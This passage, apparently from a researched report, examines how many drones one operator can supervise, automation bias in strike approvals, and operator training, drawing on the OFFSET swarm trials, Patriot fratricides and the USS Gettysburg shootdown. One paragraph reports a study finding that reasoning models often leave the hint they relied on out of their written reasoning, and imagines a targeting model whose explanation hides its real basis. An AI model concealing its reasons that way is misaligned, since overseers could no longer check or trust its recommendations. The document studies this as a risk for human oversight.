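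Interaction time also grows with the size of the team. Olsen and Goodrich divide an intervention into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots. Software can choose for the operator, but it may keep selecting a broken robot that would be better abandoned, or leave the operator unsure why it selected that robot. Olsen and Goodrich thought the effort of understanding each new situation was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots become.

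### One commander and a hundred robots

An operator can supervise many more vehicles by giving orders to groups. If 100 drones fly in five groups of 20, and each group needs 30 seconds of attention and can then be left for 120 seconds, the operator has just enough time to attend to the other four before returning to the first. The calculation holds only while the groups stay together. If an obstacle or jamming splits one group into four, the operator suddenly has eight groups to manage.

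DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried this approach in a programme called OFFSET. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. Their evidence comes from the programme's last field exercise, held in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. One commander at a time used a virtual-reality headset to direct a swarm of small drones and ground robots through a mock town.

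Before each mission the team wrote a plan in phases, and the commander started each phase when conditions seemed right. The commander could also add a tactic during the mission, such as surveying the outside of a building. Software then picked suitable robots nearby, so the commander did not steer individual robots. Drones with low batteries could swap places with others without an order. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* quotes Adams comparing the commander to an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

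The researchers estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds. Wearable sensors and a noise meter supplied data, such as heart-rate variability and posture, on mental effort, listening, speaking and physical effort. A separate model supplied the visual workload. An algorithm combined the five into one score, with scores below 25 classed as underload and scores of 60 or more as overload. Overload accounted for 3.2% of the 12,181 usable estimates, or about 32 minutes out of 17 hours. The commanders completed their missions, though their workload frequently crossed the overload threshold.

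This is the best field evidence that one person can direct a large swarm, but it comes from only two commanders. Both had helped develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week. The algorithm was trained on a different task, a laboratory simulation of supervising a remotely piloted aircraft, so its threshold may not be the point at which these commanders would have started to make mistakes.

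"One person" also leaves out the people on the ground who changed the drones' batteries during missions and walked among the drones with a device that revived those the simulated enemy had put out of action. Another OFFSET team divided its people into five roles, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). One person led the mission, another operated the swarm, an engineer monitored the robots' condition, and other staff worked in the field.

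More importantly for weapons, the exercise involved little judgement about targets. Printed tags stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs, and a robot identified each one by looking up its code. A real swarm would find people and vehicles that someone has to identify. If 100 drones each propose one target an hour, and a proper check takes three minutes, the checks take five hours of work every hour. Orders to groups save time on movement, but an operator has to judge 20 different targets individually. A unit can have one person direct the swarm and others approve its attacks, but the true ratio of people to drones is then much higher than the headline figure.

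### Wingmen and crews in Ukraine

A fighter pilot who directs uncrewed aircraft, often called wingmen, has less attention to give them because the pilot must also fly. If the drones in the first example flew beside a pilot who could give them 40% of their time, the fan-out would fall from five to two.

In trials so far, each operator has controlled two or three drones. In July 2025 the US Air Force Research Laboratory announced an exercise in which the pilots of an F-16 and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones. A month earlier, Boeing had reported that an operator aboard an Australian E-7A radar aircraft controlled two MQ-28 Ghost Bats and a third, simulated one. These trials show that the links and controls work. They are weak evidence that two or three is a safe number in combat, because the announcements gave no workload measurements. In combat, a pilot may be evading a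 missile when a drone needs a decision.

Ukraine's experience is a useful check on claims about swarms. According to CSIS, a typical strike there with one first-person-view drone takes three to six people. The fan-out formula omits much of their work, such as preparing the payload and watching for jamming, and a drone that flies itself removes only part of the pilot's job. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit using software from the company Swarmer sent out three drones with a team of three, for a job that would otherwise have needed nine people. That would be a large reduction in crew for an army short of soldiers, though it is still one person per drone.

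Laboratory results vary widely. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one operator controlled from one to 12 aircraft. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems found that most were laboratory-based, with limited relevance to real operations. A unit should therefore be wary of basing its limit on someone else's experiment.

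### Too little work

As drones need less help, the formula allows one operator to supervise more of them. A drone that can be left for an hour and then needs 30 seconds of attention has a fan-out of 121. But an operator with ten such drones is busy only 8% of the time, and may not be paying attention when one of them needs help. Cummings and Mitchell point out that boredom can reduce situation awareness just as overload can.

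Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, described the work of air-defence crews as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The average workload over such a day is close to zero. A planner who looked only at that average would give the crew more systems to supervise, which would make the minute of panic harder to handle.

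There is strong evidence that vigilance declines over time. In experiments published in 1948, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a plain dial for two hours and report when it made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Bainbridge's warning about monitoring was based on research of this kind.

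Supervising drones is more varied than watching a dial, but people's attention still wanders. In a later experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Cummings and her colleagues asked 30 people to supervise simulated vehicles for four hours with very little to do. The best performer paid the most attention, but the next-best scored almost as high while being distracted about 30% of the time. Some distraction may therefore do little harm when events are slow, but an operator facing an incoming missile has much less time to recover from a lapse.

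Shorter watches are the simplest remedy for boredom, but they require more crews, which offsets some of the savings expected from automation. A unit can also give operators useful work that they can drop immediately, such as checking old tracks against flight plans. Giving them more weapons to supervise is a worse remedy, because all the weapons may need attention at once.

Another method is to insert simulated events into the real display, as some airports do by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage. This keeps the operator alert and lets the unit measure how many events the operator misses. It is dangerous on a weapons console, because an operator might dismiss a real missile as another test, or a battery in automatic mode might fire at a false track. It is safer to use simulated events only on a console that cannot fire, while another crew watches for real threats.

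### Setting a limit and revising it

A unit can start with the formula, using times measured with its own operators and drones. It should treat the result as an upper limit and test lower numbers. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving people more robots until the team's results stop improving. The safe number may be lower, because the team's total output can still rise while individual drones wait longer.

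Trials should test how operators handle failures, because almost any number of systems looks manageable when nothing goes wrong. The trials should include a lost radio link, a false navigation signal, a wrongly labelled target and several failures at once. They should also include a failure after two quiet hours, to show the effects of boredom. Testers need to record how long the operator took to notice each problem, how long the vehicle waited and which events the operator missed.

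Workload measurements help to explain these results but cannot replace them. An operator who misses one failure in five is supervising too many vehicles, even if the operator feels comfortable and the workload score is low. Operators' own ratings are easy to collect, but the OFFSET commanders gave one only every ten minutes, and ratings that far apart can miss a short period of overload. Sensors record continuously, but the score at which performance suffers may differ from person to person. A second task, such as mental arithmetic, shows how much attention the operator has left, but it should be used only in a simulator.

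The test also needs enough planted failures. If operators miss none of 20, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 5% takes about 60 failures without a miss, which a unit can spread over many exercises. The acceptable miss rate should depend on how much harm a miss could do, so it can be higher for reconnaissance drones than for drones that fire unless stopped.

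One fixed number will not suit every mission. A commander might allow four drones in clear conditions and two under jamming, and name in advance who takes over the other two. If nobody is free to take them, they should circle or return to base with their weapons off. The commander should make the change before the operator starts to struggle. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) reports two studies with 34 participants who monitored simulated swarms. Perceived workload stayed elevated after a small cut in swarm size, while a large change in either direction tended to reset it. If that holds for real operators, removing one drone out of ten will bring little immediate relief.

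The unit also needs to retest the limit whenever the software, the enemy's jamming or the operators' other duties change. Between tests, it can use its mission records to check how long drones waited and how often operators failed to notice a problem. If waits grow longer, the commander should lower the limit before looking for the cause. The unit should have to repeat the trials that include failures before raising the limit, because even an operator with too many drones can have a run of quiet missions before something goes wrong.

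## Checking the machine's recommendations

An operator supervising a manageable number of systems still has to decide whether to accept each recommendation the systems make. Automation bias leads operators to accept bad recommendations, while unjustified distrust, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, leads them to reject good ones. Checking reduces the number of mistakes only if the operator stops more bad recommendations than good ones.

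### When a check helps

Suppose 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong. An operator reviews them all, catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 5% of the 90 correct recommendations. Four errors get through and the operator adds 4.5 new ones, so 8.5 mistakes remain instead of 10. If the operator catches only 40% of the errors, the total is 10.5, which is worse than having no review.

Suppose the machine is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the operator catches a share *c* of its errors but overrides a share *w* of its correct recommendations. The check reduces mistakes when *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. In this example, the operator has to catch more than 45% of the errors.

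| Machine's errors per 100 | Errors the operator catches | Correct recommendations the operator overrides | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 5% | 8.5 |
| 10 | 40% | 5% | 10.5 |
| 10 | 40% | 2% | 7.8 |
| 2 | 60% | 5% | 5.7 |
| 2 | 60% | 1% | 1.8 |

An operator who catches 40% of the machine's errors can do more good than one who catches 60%, if the first overrides fewer correct recommendations. Avoiding these mistaken overrides matters more as the machine improves. If the machine makes two errors per 100 recommendations, an operator who overrides 5% of the correct ones makes the results worse even if they catch both errors, because they also override about five correct recommendations.

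People also seem to check reliable machines less carefully. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, uses this example to argue that a human in the loop is no safeguard in itself. She is right about that, but nobody can be as sure that a machine will be better than people at identifying targets in a new war, because that task varies more than a catapult launch, which is much the same every time.

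The calculation also weights all mistakes equally. If every recommendation is a proposal to strike, the operator who catches 40% of the errors prevents 4 wrongful strikes and blocks 4.5 justified ones. The check is still worthwhile if a wrongful strike does at least 1.13 times as much harm as a missed justified one. That condition is easier to meet when the target is a building than when it is an incoming missile.

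Some people would object to using error counts to decide whether a person should check the machine's recommendations. The ICRC's position on decisions about human life is a reason to involve a person even if the machine makes fewer mistakes. But an officer who approves every recommendation does not answer this objection. Whatever the reason for having a check, it must be able to change the outcome.

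### An experiment with 9,000 adults

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, responded to advice from a machine. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

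After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant identified ten aircraft. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each, and some features were partly or completely hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

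Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, a measure that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. Horowitz and Kahn's model predicted a rate of 20% for people with the least background, a peak of 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. They attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

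Skill at the task also affected how often people changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

These results are only indirect evidence of automation bias. Half the advice was right, so changing an answer was often sensible. Participants also had good reason to consider advice, because they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than guessing. The figure for people with the most background is also uncertain, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

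The experiment was also a survey of the public, with a single task and no lives at stake. Horowitz and Kahn call for research on people directly involved in military work and on other tasks. Still, the peak suggests that a short AI course carries a risk, because a little knowledge may increase reliance on the machine before more knowledge reduces it.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with the 702 members of the public in the 2022 nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

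The researchers based their main comparison on the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. The cadets switched to a wrong answer suggested by the AI in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. Among only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

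The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, whether it was an AI or a person. The public barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Listening more to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but in this experiment the advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of the description.

The study's figures on distrust are less convincing. It reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that distrust was far more common than automation bias. But under the experiment's design, only about 262 of the cadets' 1,180 easier rounds should have included correct AI advice, and the study counts 229 rejections.

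Correct advice contradicts a cadet only if the cadet's first answer was wrong. For all 229 supposed rejections to be real, the cadets must have started with the wrong answer in at least 87% of the rounds with correct advice, although they had scored 77% during practice. In many of the 229 cases, then, cadets were probably keeping an answer that was already right. If so, these totals don't show how often cadets distrusted good advice.

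The lower rate of automation bias is better supported, but training may not be the cause. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further than the experiment can support, because the study did not randomly assign cadets to receive AI training. The cadets were better at the task than the public, who scored 52% in practice, and 59% of the cadets studied science or engineering, compared with 36% of the public. The cadets also took the test three years later than the public, when AI tools were much more familiar.

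The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, which makes training a plausible explanation. But they could not adjust for differences they did not measure, such as whatever leads a person to apply to West Point and get in. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot definitively prove that training caused the gap. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

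The test also covered only one form of automation bias, accepting a wrong recommendation. Another is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. A crew that relies on alarms may overlook a missile that the software never flagged, and checking recommendations will not help because the software made none.

### Simulated decisions to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested 135 students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. To make the stakes feel more serious, they first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction from a drone strike.

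In each round, participants saw eight aerial images in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence. A robot gave its opinion, then participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and its opinions were random.

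When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their answers 58% of the time and the online participants 67% of the time. The students' accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, and the online group's from 65% to 41%. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their answers in 68% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65% of disagreements with a plain machine that used a text box.

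These participants trusted the robot too much, but they had little else to rely on. They were unsure of their own memory, could not look at the symbols again and never learned whether their earlier answers had been right. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military targeting and that future studies should include people with relevant expertise.

An experiment on 2,015 Israeli military personnel found nearly the opposite. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, and two colleagues tested them with a replica of a real AI targeting system. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, according to the study's abstract as quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

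*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

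Participants may have been right to approve the software's proposals less often, since those proposals may deserve more caution. The comparison is also a weak test for automation bias, because participants could have approved too many bad strikes from both sources while still favoring the human's. To measure undue distrust or automation bias, researchers need proposals with known right answers, and need to count separately how often people accept bad proposals and reject good ones.

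The two results are compatible. Holbrook's participants doubted their own memory and had only the robot to consult. The Israeli participants were judging a proposal to kill, and may have seen refusal as the cautious choice. Neither experiment reproduced a headquarters under pressure to approve hundreds of targets a day. Officers there may hesitate less after reviewing two hundred proposals on a long shift than they would over a single proposal in a study.

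Researchers in Australia also found signs of distrust when they put participants through realistic simulations of decisions to use lethal force. They reported through the Australian Army Research Centre that people working with an AI tool may sometimes ignore its data entirely. Ignoring the data is as dangerous as blind trust if the tool has correctly identified someone as a civilian.

Asking operators whether they trust a system is a poor way to find out how they will use it. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reported that American service members had doubts about working with machines in a hypothetical war with a major rival. But stated trust can differ from behaviour. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people an aid for identifying colours and changed its reliability during the task, from 50%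 to 100% for one group and the reverse for the other. People's dependence on the aid followed its reliability, but their stated trust did not differ between the groups. A unit will therefore learn more from comparing operators' decisions with the right answers than from a questionnaire.

### Confidence scores and written explanations

An operator who cannot check everything may use the machine's confidence scores to decide what to check. Suppose the operator has time to check only 20 of 100 recommendations and picks the 20 with the lowest scores. Ten of the 100 are wrong. If eight of the errors are among those 20, the operator reviews most of the errors with a fifth of the checking. If only three are, seven errors go unchecked, and picking 20 recommendations at random would have worked almost as well. A buyer can test the scores on past cases before anyone relies on them.

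Confidence scores from language models, the programs behind chatbots, need particular care. A language model that is asked how sure it is can write "95%" the same way it writes any other text, so the number does not necessarily mean that 95 out of 100 such answers are right.

Fluent explanations can add to the problem. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from language models with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The overestimate shrank when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, so a well-tested statement of uncertainty can help.

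An explanation may also leave out the real reason for an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to test questions. When a model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek's R1. Newer models may behave differently.

The same fault would be serious in targeting. A model might recommend striking a building because an old database lists it as military, but mention only the trucks parked outside in its explanation. An operator could then confirm that the trucks are there without checking the database entry behind the recommendation.

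Explanations can still be useful. The Israeli study found that explanation features reduced distrust and led to more thoughtful evaluations. But Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, warn that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs in that review made people question the output and verify it independently. A dated image the operator can open is therefore likely to help more than a well-written paragraph on why a building is suspicious. The experiments on language models used civilian questions, so this advice still needs testing with military staff.

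An operator's confidence can mislead too, so feeling certain is a poor reason to skip a check at the end of a long watch. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, researchers asked people to find undersea threats with and without automatic cues to possible targets. Tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. The cues did not improve detection when people were alert, but performance with them did not decline with fatigue.

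### A checking procedure

An officer reviewing a proposal to strike a building should write down their own view of the evidence before seeing the machine's recommendation. This is not enough protection by itself. Holbrook's participants answered first and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. No group in that experiment saw the robot's opinion first, so the results do not show how much answering first helped.

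Holbrook and colleagues cite some evidence from a civilian task, an experiment on planning healthy meals in which Buçinca and colleagues reduced excessive trust with measures that made people think more analytically. Holbrook and colleagues suggest having people deliberate before they receive advice, or giving advice only on request, but have not tested either approach for decisions to kill.

It is hard to hide the machine's opinion from a reviewer when the software proposed every building in the queue. A headquarters can mix in harmless sites that look plausible, so that the reviewer cannot assume the software judged a given building to be a target. The headquarters can also use these sites to measure how often reviewers catch errors, but it must block strikes on them in case a reviewer approves one by mistake.

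The officer should then consult a source that the machine did not use. If the recommendation came from a database and an old satellite image, that source could be a new image or someone who knows the neighbourhood. The 2025 review supports independent verification in general, but none of the military experiments described here compared reviewers with and without a separate source.

Next, the officer should ask what evidence would show the recommendation to be wrong, and look for it. For a supposed military building, this evidence might be a playground, a public entrance or a school's website. The question should be specific, because a general one such as "Is there any reason for doubt?" is easy to answer with a quick no.

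The closest test of this step involved a moral choice rather than an error. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked with a robot or human adviser in a command simulation for three months. They then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. The adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 cadets changed their answers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original answer. Robot and human advisers had about the same influence.

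This suggests that hearing the opposite case can undo the effect of a recommendation. But every cadet heard the arguments in the same order, so they may have just followed the latest advice. The dilemma also had no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show that their judgement improved. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing values together, so that neither comes last. If the same software writes both cases, however, it may base both on the same bad data, so the officer still has to look at the building.

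After deciding, the officer should record the reason in a sentence that names the evidence and its date. "Matches the target profile" is not enough, because it only repeats the machine's conclusion. None of these experiments tested whether recording a reason helps people catch errors, but it takes little time. If each reason takes 30 seconds, recording 240 of them takes two hours in total, spread over all the reviewers. Under pressure, staff may paste the same sentence into every record, so a supervisor should read a sample.

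If time runs out before the check is complete, the officer should refuse the recommendation. These experiments did not test this step either, and it would delay some justified strikes. Suppose reviewers run out of time on 20 of the 100 recommendations in the first example, and the errors are spread evenly. Refusing all 20 stops two wrongful strikes and delays 18 justified ones. Like holding fire by default, this rule is better suited to strikes on buildings than to defence against incoming missiles.

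Officers will refuse a machine's recommendation only if their orders allow it and their commanders do not punish them for it. Kahn and colleagues point out that organisations can instruct staff, through standing procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A more sceptical reviewer may not be free to correct the organisation's error.

Most of these steps have no direct military evidence behind them, so a headquarters should test the whole procedure on past cases with known answers. It can have one group of reviewers use the procedure and another use the ordinary screen, then compare both groups with the machine alone. It needs to count both the errors caught and the correct recommendations rejected, because a procedure that catches more errors can still increase the total number of mistakes. Suppose 10 of every 100 strike recommendations are wrong. If the procedure raised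 the share of errors caught from 40% to 60%, but also raised the share of correct recommendations rejected from 5% to 8%, total mistakes would rise from 10.5 to 11.2 per 100 recommendations. The headquarters would then have to decide whether preventing two more wrongful strikes was worth blocking 2.7 more justified ones.

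## Training operators and keeping their skill

A checking procedure works only if the person following it can recognise an error. A Patriot crew with 17 seconds to decide must already know how a returning aircraft usually looks on the screen. Automated systems tend to be more complex than the ones they replace, so operators have more to learn and, as Bainbridge warned, less practice. Armed forces have often expected automation to reduce the need for training because the machine does more of the work, but Hawley calls this one of the most common myths about automation.

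### What a supervisor needs to know

An operator should be able to explain why the system gave a track its label. To do that, the crew that shot down the Tornado would have needed to know how easily a friendly aircraft could match the missile profile. An instructor can test this by showing an operator a labelled track and asking what change in speed, course or IFF reply would alter the label.

Operators also need to know where the system has failed before. The best training material is recordings of those failures from tests and real operations, because a written warning that "misclassification may occur" doesn't help anyone recognise one.

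Normal operation is harder to teach in a classroom because it differs from place to place. An operator has to know which routes friendly aircraft take home, how often false tracks appear and how often a friendly aircraft fails to answer the IFF query. If the equipment has been losing replies all week, a missing reply is weak evidence of an enemy. Operators who have stood watch there know these local patterns and need to tell their replacements about them.

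Taking over from the automation is a separate skill. The crew must know which control mode is active, how to stop an engagement, and which jobs become theirs when they switch off an automatic function. Hawley notes that people who have only been watching are slow to regain control, so crews should practise taking over in timed drills that begin with a quiet period.

### Tacit knowledge and simulators

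Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people acquire it by trial and error and cannot fully put it into words. Coeckelbergh and Funk give the example of a swordsman, who relies on trained senses, quick perception and a feel for distance that no textbook can supply. A computer may have far more data than any person, but they ask whether having data is the same as having knowledge. They also ask whether live pictures and a joystick in an isolated container can replace what a soldier on the battlefield perceives with the whole body.

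They leave these questions open, and the answers depend on the job. An infantry soldier deciding whether a man is reaching for a weapon uses many cues that a camera does not transmit. A Patriot operator never had such contact with the target, since even a fully manual radar operator works from a screen. But console operators have tacit knowledge too. Experienced ones may sense that a track labeled as a missile is moving like an aircraft before they can say why, or hear doubt in a colleague's voice.

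An operator's intuition is worth checking, but it is not always right. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that expert intuition deserves trust only when the environment has regular patterns and the expert has had a chance to learn them. An air-defence crew that rarely fires has little chance to learn them in service.

A simulator can supply much of the missing experience. The real console is a screen, so a simulator can reproduce nearly everything on it. It can also show operators more doubtful tracks in a week than they might see in a career, each with a known answer. Operators can learn to read the display, use the controls and take over quickly without endangering anyone.

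It is much harder to simulate the fear of being the target, or the fatigue of the fourth month at sea. Hawley thinks the most serious limit is the difficulty of training for extreme situations, which most need a skilled person. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that designers cannot simulate a fault they don't know about. The simulator's designers may also share the weapon designers' mistaken beliefs. If both groups believe that the system never confuses an aircraft with a missile, no trainee will see that mistake in the simulator. Recordings of real traffic reduce this problem because they contain oddities that nobody thought to invent.

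A more realistic simulator does not necessarily train operators better. Hawley writes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that more than 50 years of military research show that the design of instruction often matters more than the equipment.

Skills also fade without practice. A 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. On a normal distribution, this puts the average person below about 92% of people who have just finished training. The loss was smaller for physical tasks than for cognitive ones. A supervisor's judgement may therefore fade faster than the bodily skills in Coeckelbergh and Funk's example, and quick handling of the controls is poor evidence that the supervisor still has that judgement.

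### The Patriot Vigilance project

In 2004 Major General Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain how the Army's air-defence branch came to shoot down two allied aircraft. Official boards had already studied each incident. Vane worried about crews who lacked vigilance, did not understand what their screens showed and had what he called an "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the boards' documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. The work became known as the Patriot Vigilance project.

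Hawley recounts that units taught crews to fight an air battle much as they taught them to set up the battery, by repeating a fixed routine until they could do it well. The Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" for neglecting judgement. Drills suit setting up a launcher because the steps are the same every time. In an air battle, the machine can already handle familiar sequences, so the drills prepared crews for the situations in which the crews were least needed.

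Units also evaluated crews on these routines, so a crew with good scores believed it was ready for combat. The board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The Army's usual assignments also put inexperienced soldiers in key positions in the control station and at battalion headquarters. This was partly a result of earlier success. After the Gulf War of 1991, Hawley writes, the Army reduced both its crews' experience and the amount of training they received.

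The team recommended redesigning the work so that soldiers made the real firing decisions, and raising the crews' expertise. In Armed Forces Journal, Hawley explains that he avoided the word "training" because by expertise he meant the ability to think critically about a developing situation, using broad technical and tactical knowledge. This takes job-focused instruction, experience, mentoring and time, and he cites research showing that people need several years of full-time work just to become competent. The Defense Science Board separately asked for confusing scenarios containing "unbriefed surprises".

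Equipment was easier to change than training. The Army replaced the workaround of putting launchers on standby with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the battery engages a track. The team was mildly surprised that each such change required new training, because crews had to learn when and how to use it.

The team and the Air Defense School also demonstrated a course based on deliberate practice, in which trainees repeatedly work on tasks just beyond their ability and an expert corrects them. Soldiers from an operational Patriot unit took part, and Hawley reports good results, though he gives no scores. Units could later buy the stand-alone training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

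### The PDB-6 test

The Army tried to fix many of Patriot's faults with a new software version, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6). It also tested a fire coordination centre at battalion level, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. The centre was meant to give firing decisions to a larger team with a better view of the airspace, because two people in a van could no longer handle them.

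The test unit trained from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. It completed the scheduled events, but individuals and crews did not reach the required performance. Hawley, whose team observed the training, lists its faults as low standards, unsuitable methods, poor feedback and too little attention to the air battle itself. During the test, crews again made simulated attacks on friendly aircraft. Dropped tracks, wrongly combined tracks and lost network connections were frequent, as they had been in 2003. Hawley gives no count of the errors.

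The test showed that new equipment alone had not solved the problem, but because the crews were poorly prepared, it could not show whether the new centre and software would help a well-trained crew. The Army's evaluators concluded that the Army's training standard did not prepare operators well enough for PDB-6. Yet the request to release the software to units mostly did not address these findings.

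Hawley was judging how the Army had treated his own recommendations, so his account needs some outside support. The evaluators' conclusion supports it. So does a later statement by J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, who reported after another Patriot test that the system's growing complexity required more expertise than the Army's training standard delivered.

By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army's courses included incidents like those of 2003 and taught soldiers to query the system before accepting a classification. But the courses were not much longer, and most of the changes just added material to old courses. Soldiers still left their positions before they became proficient. The errors that recurred in later software tests were most likely when events departed from the script and operators faced something they had not trained for.

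Hawley's assessment is nine years old, and crews may have improved since. More recent evidence about training comes from the Navy, whose larger crews and more adjustable system had seemed to offer a better model.

### The USS Gettysburg

The cruiser USS *Gettysburg* used Aegis to coordinate air defence for the *Harry S. Truman* carrier strike group. The cruiser returned to the Red Sea on 18 December 2024, after operating with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. An official told investigators that the group's joint training at sea had lasted two days and left no time to retry anything that had not worked.

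The ship's equipment was already unreliable. Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of ships and aircraft, had been degrading for weeks. The IFF system had several intermittent faults, including displaying old data. The strike group had done almost nothing about these faults, and nobody had told the sailors on watch during the shooting about them.

On 21 December the carrier launched strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen. *Gettysburg* had not helped plan them, and the air wing's air-defence briefing had not gone to every unit involved. Link 16 then failed for about three hours. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected, and commanders switched some of the strike aircraft to defending the group. The change surprised *Gettysburg*'s captain, who called his superiors to express concern.

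The watch changed in the ship's combat information centre as the aircraft returned. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault and saw the returning F/A-18s as unknown contacts. Other sailors believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the shooting. A radar aircraft overhead was also having problems.

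The crew mistook the first F/A-18 for an anti-ship missile, and the captain decided to fire. Air Force Times gives the time as 11:25 p.m. GMT, when it was already 22 December in the Red Sea. The two airmen watched the missile turn towards them and ejected before it destroyed their aircraft. About a minute later *Gettysburg* fired at a second F/A-18, and that missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The ship also targeted a third but did not fire at it.

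Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. An immediate order would have come too late to save the first aircraft but might have prevented the second launch.

The Navy published its investigation in December 2025, with many passages blacked out. It judged the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to the ship. He had low situation awareness, and his team could not help him regain it. Investigators also found the crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025).

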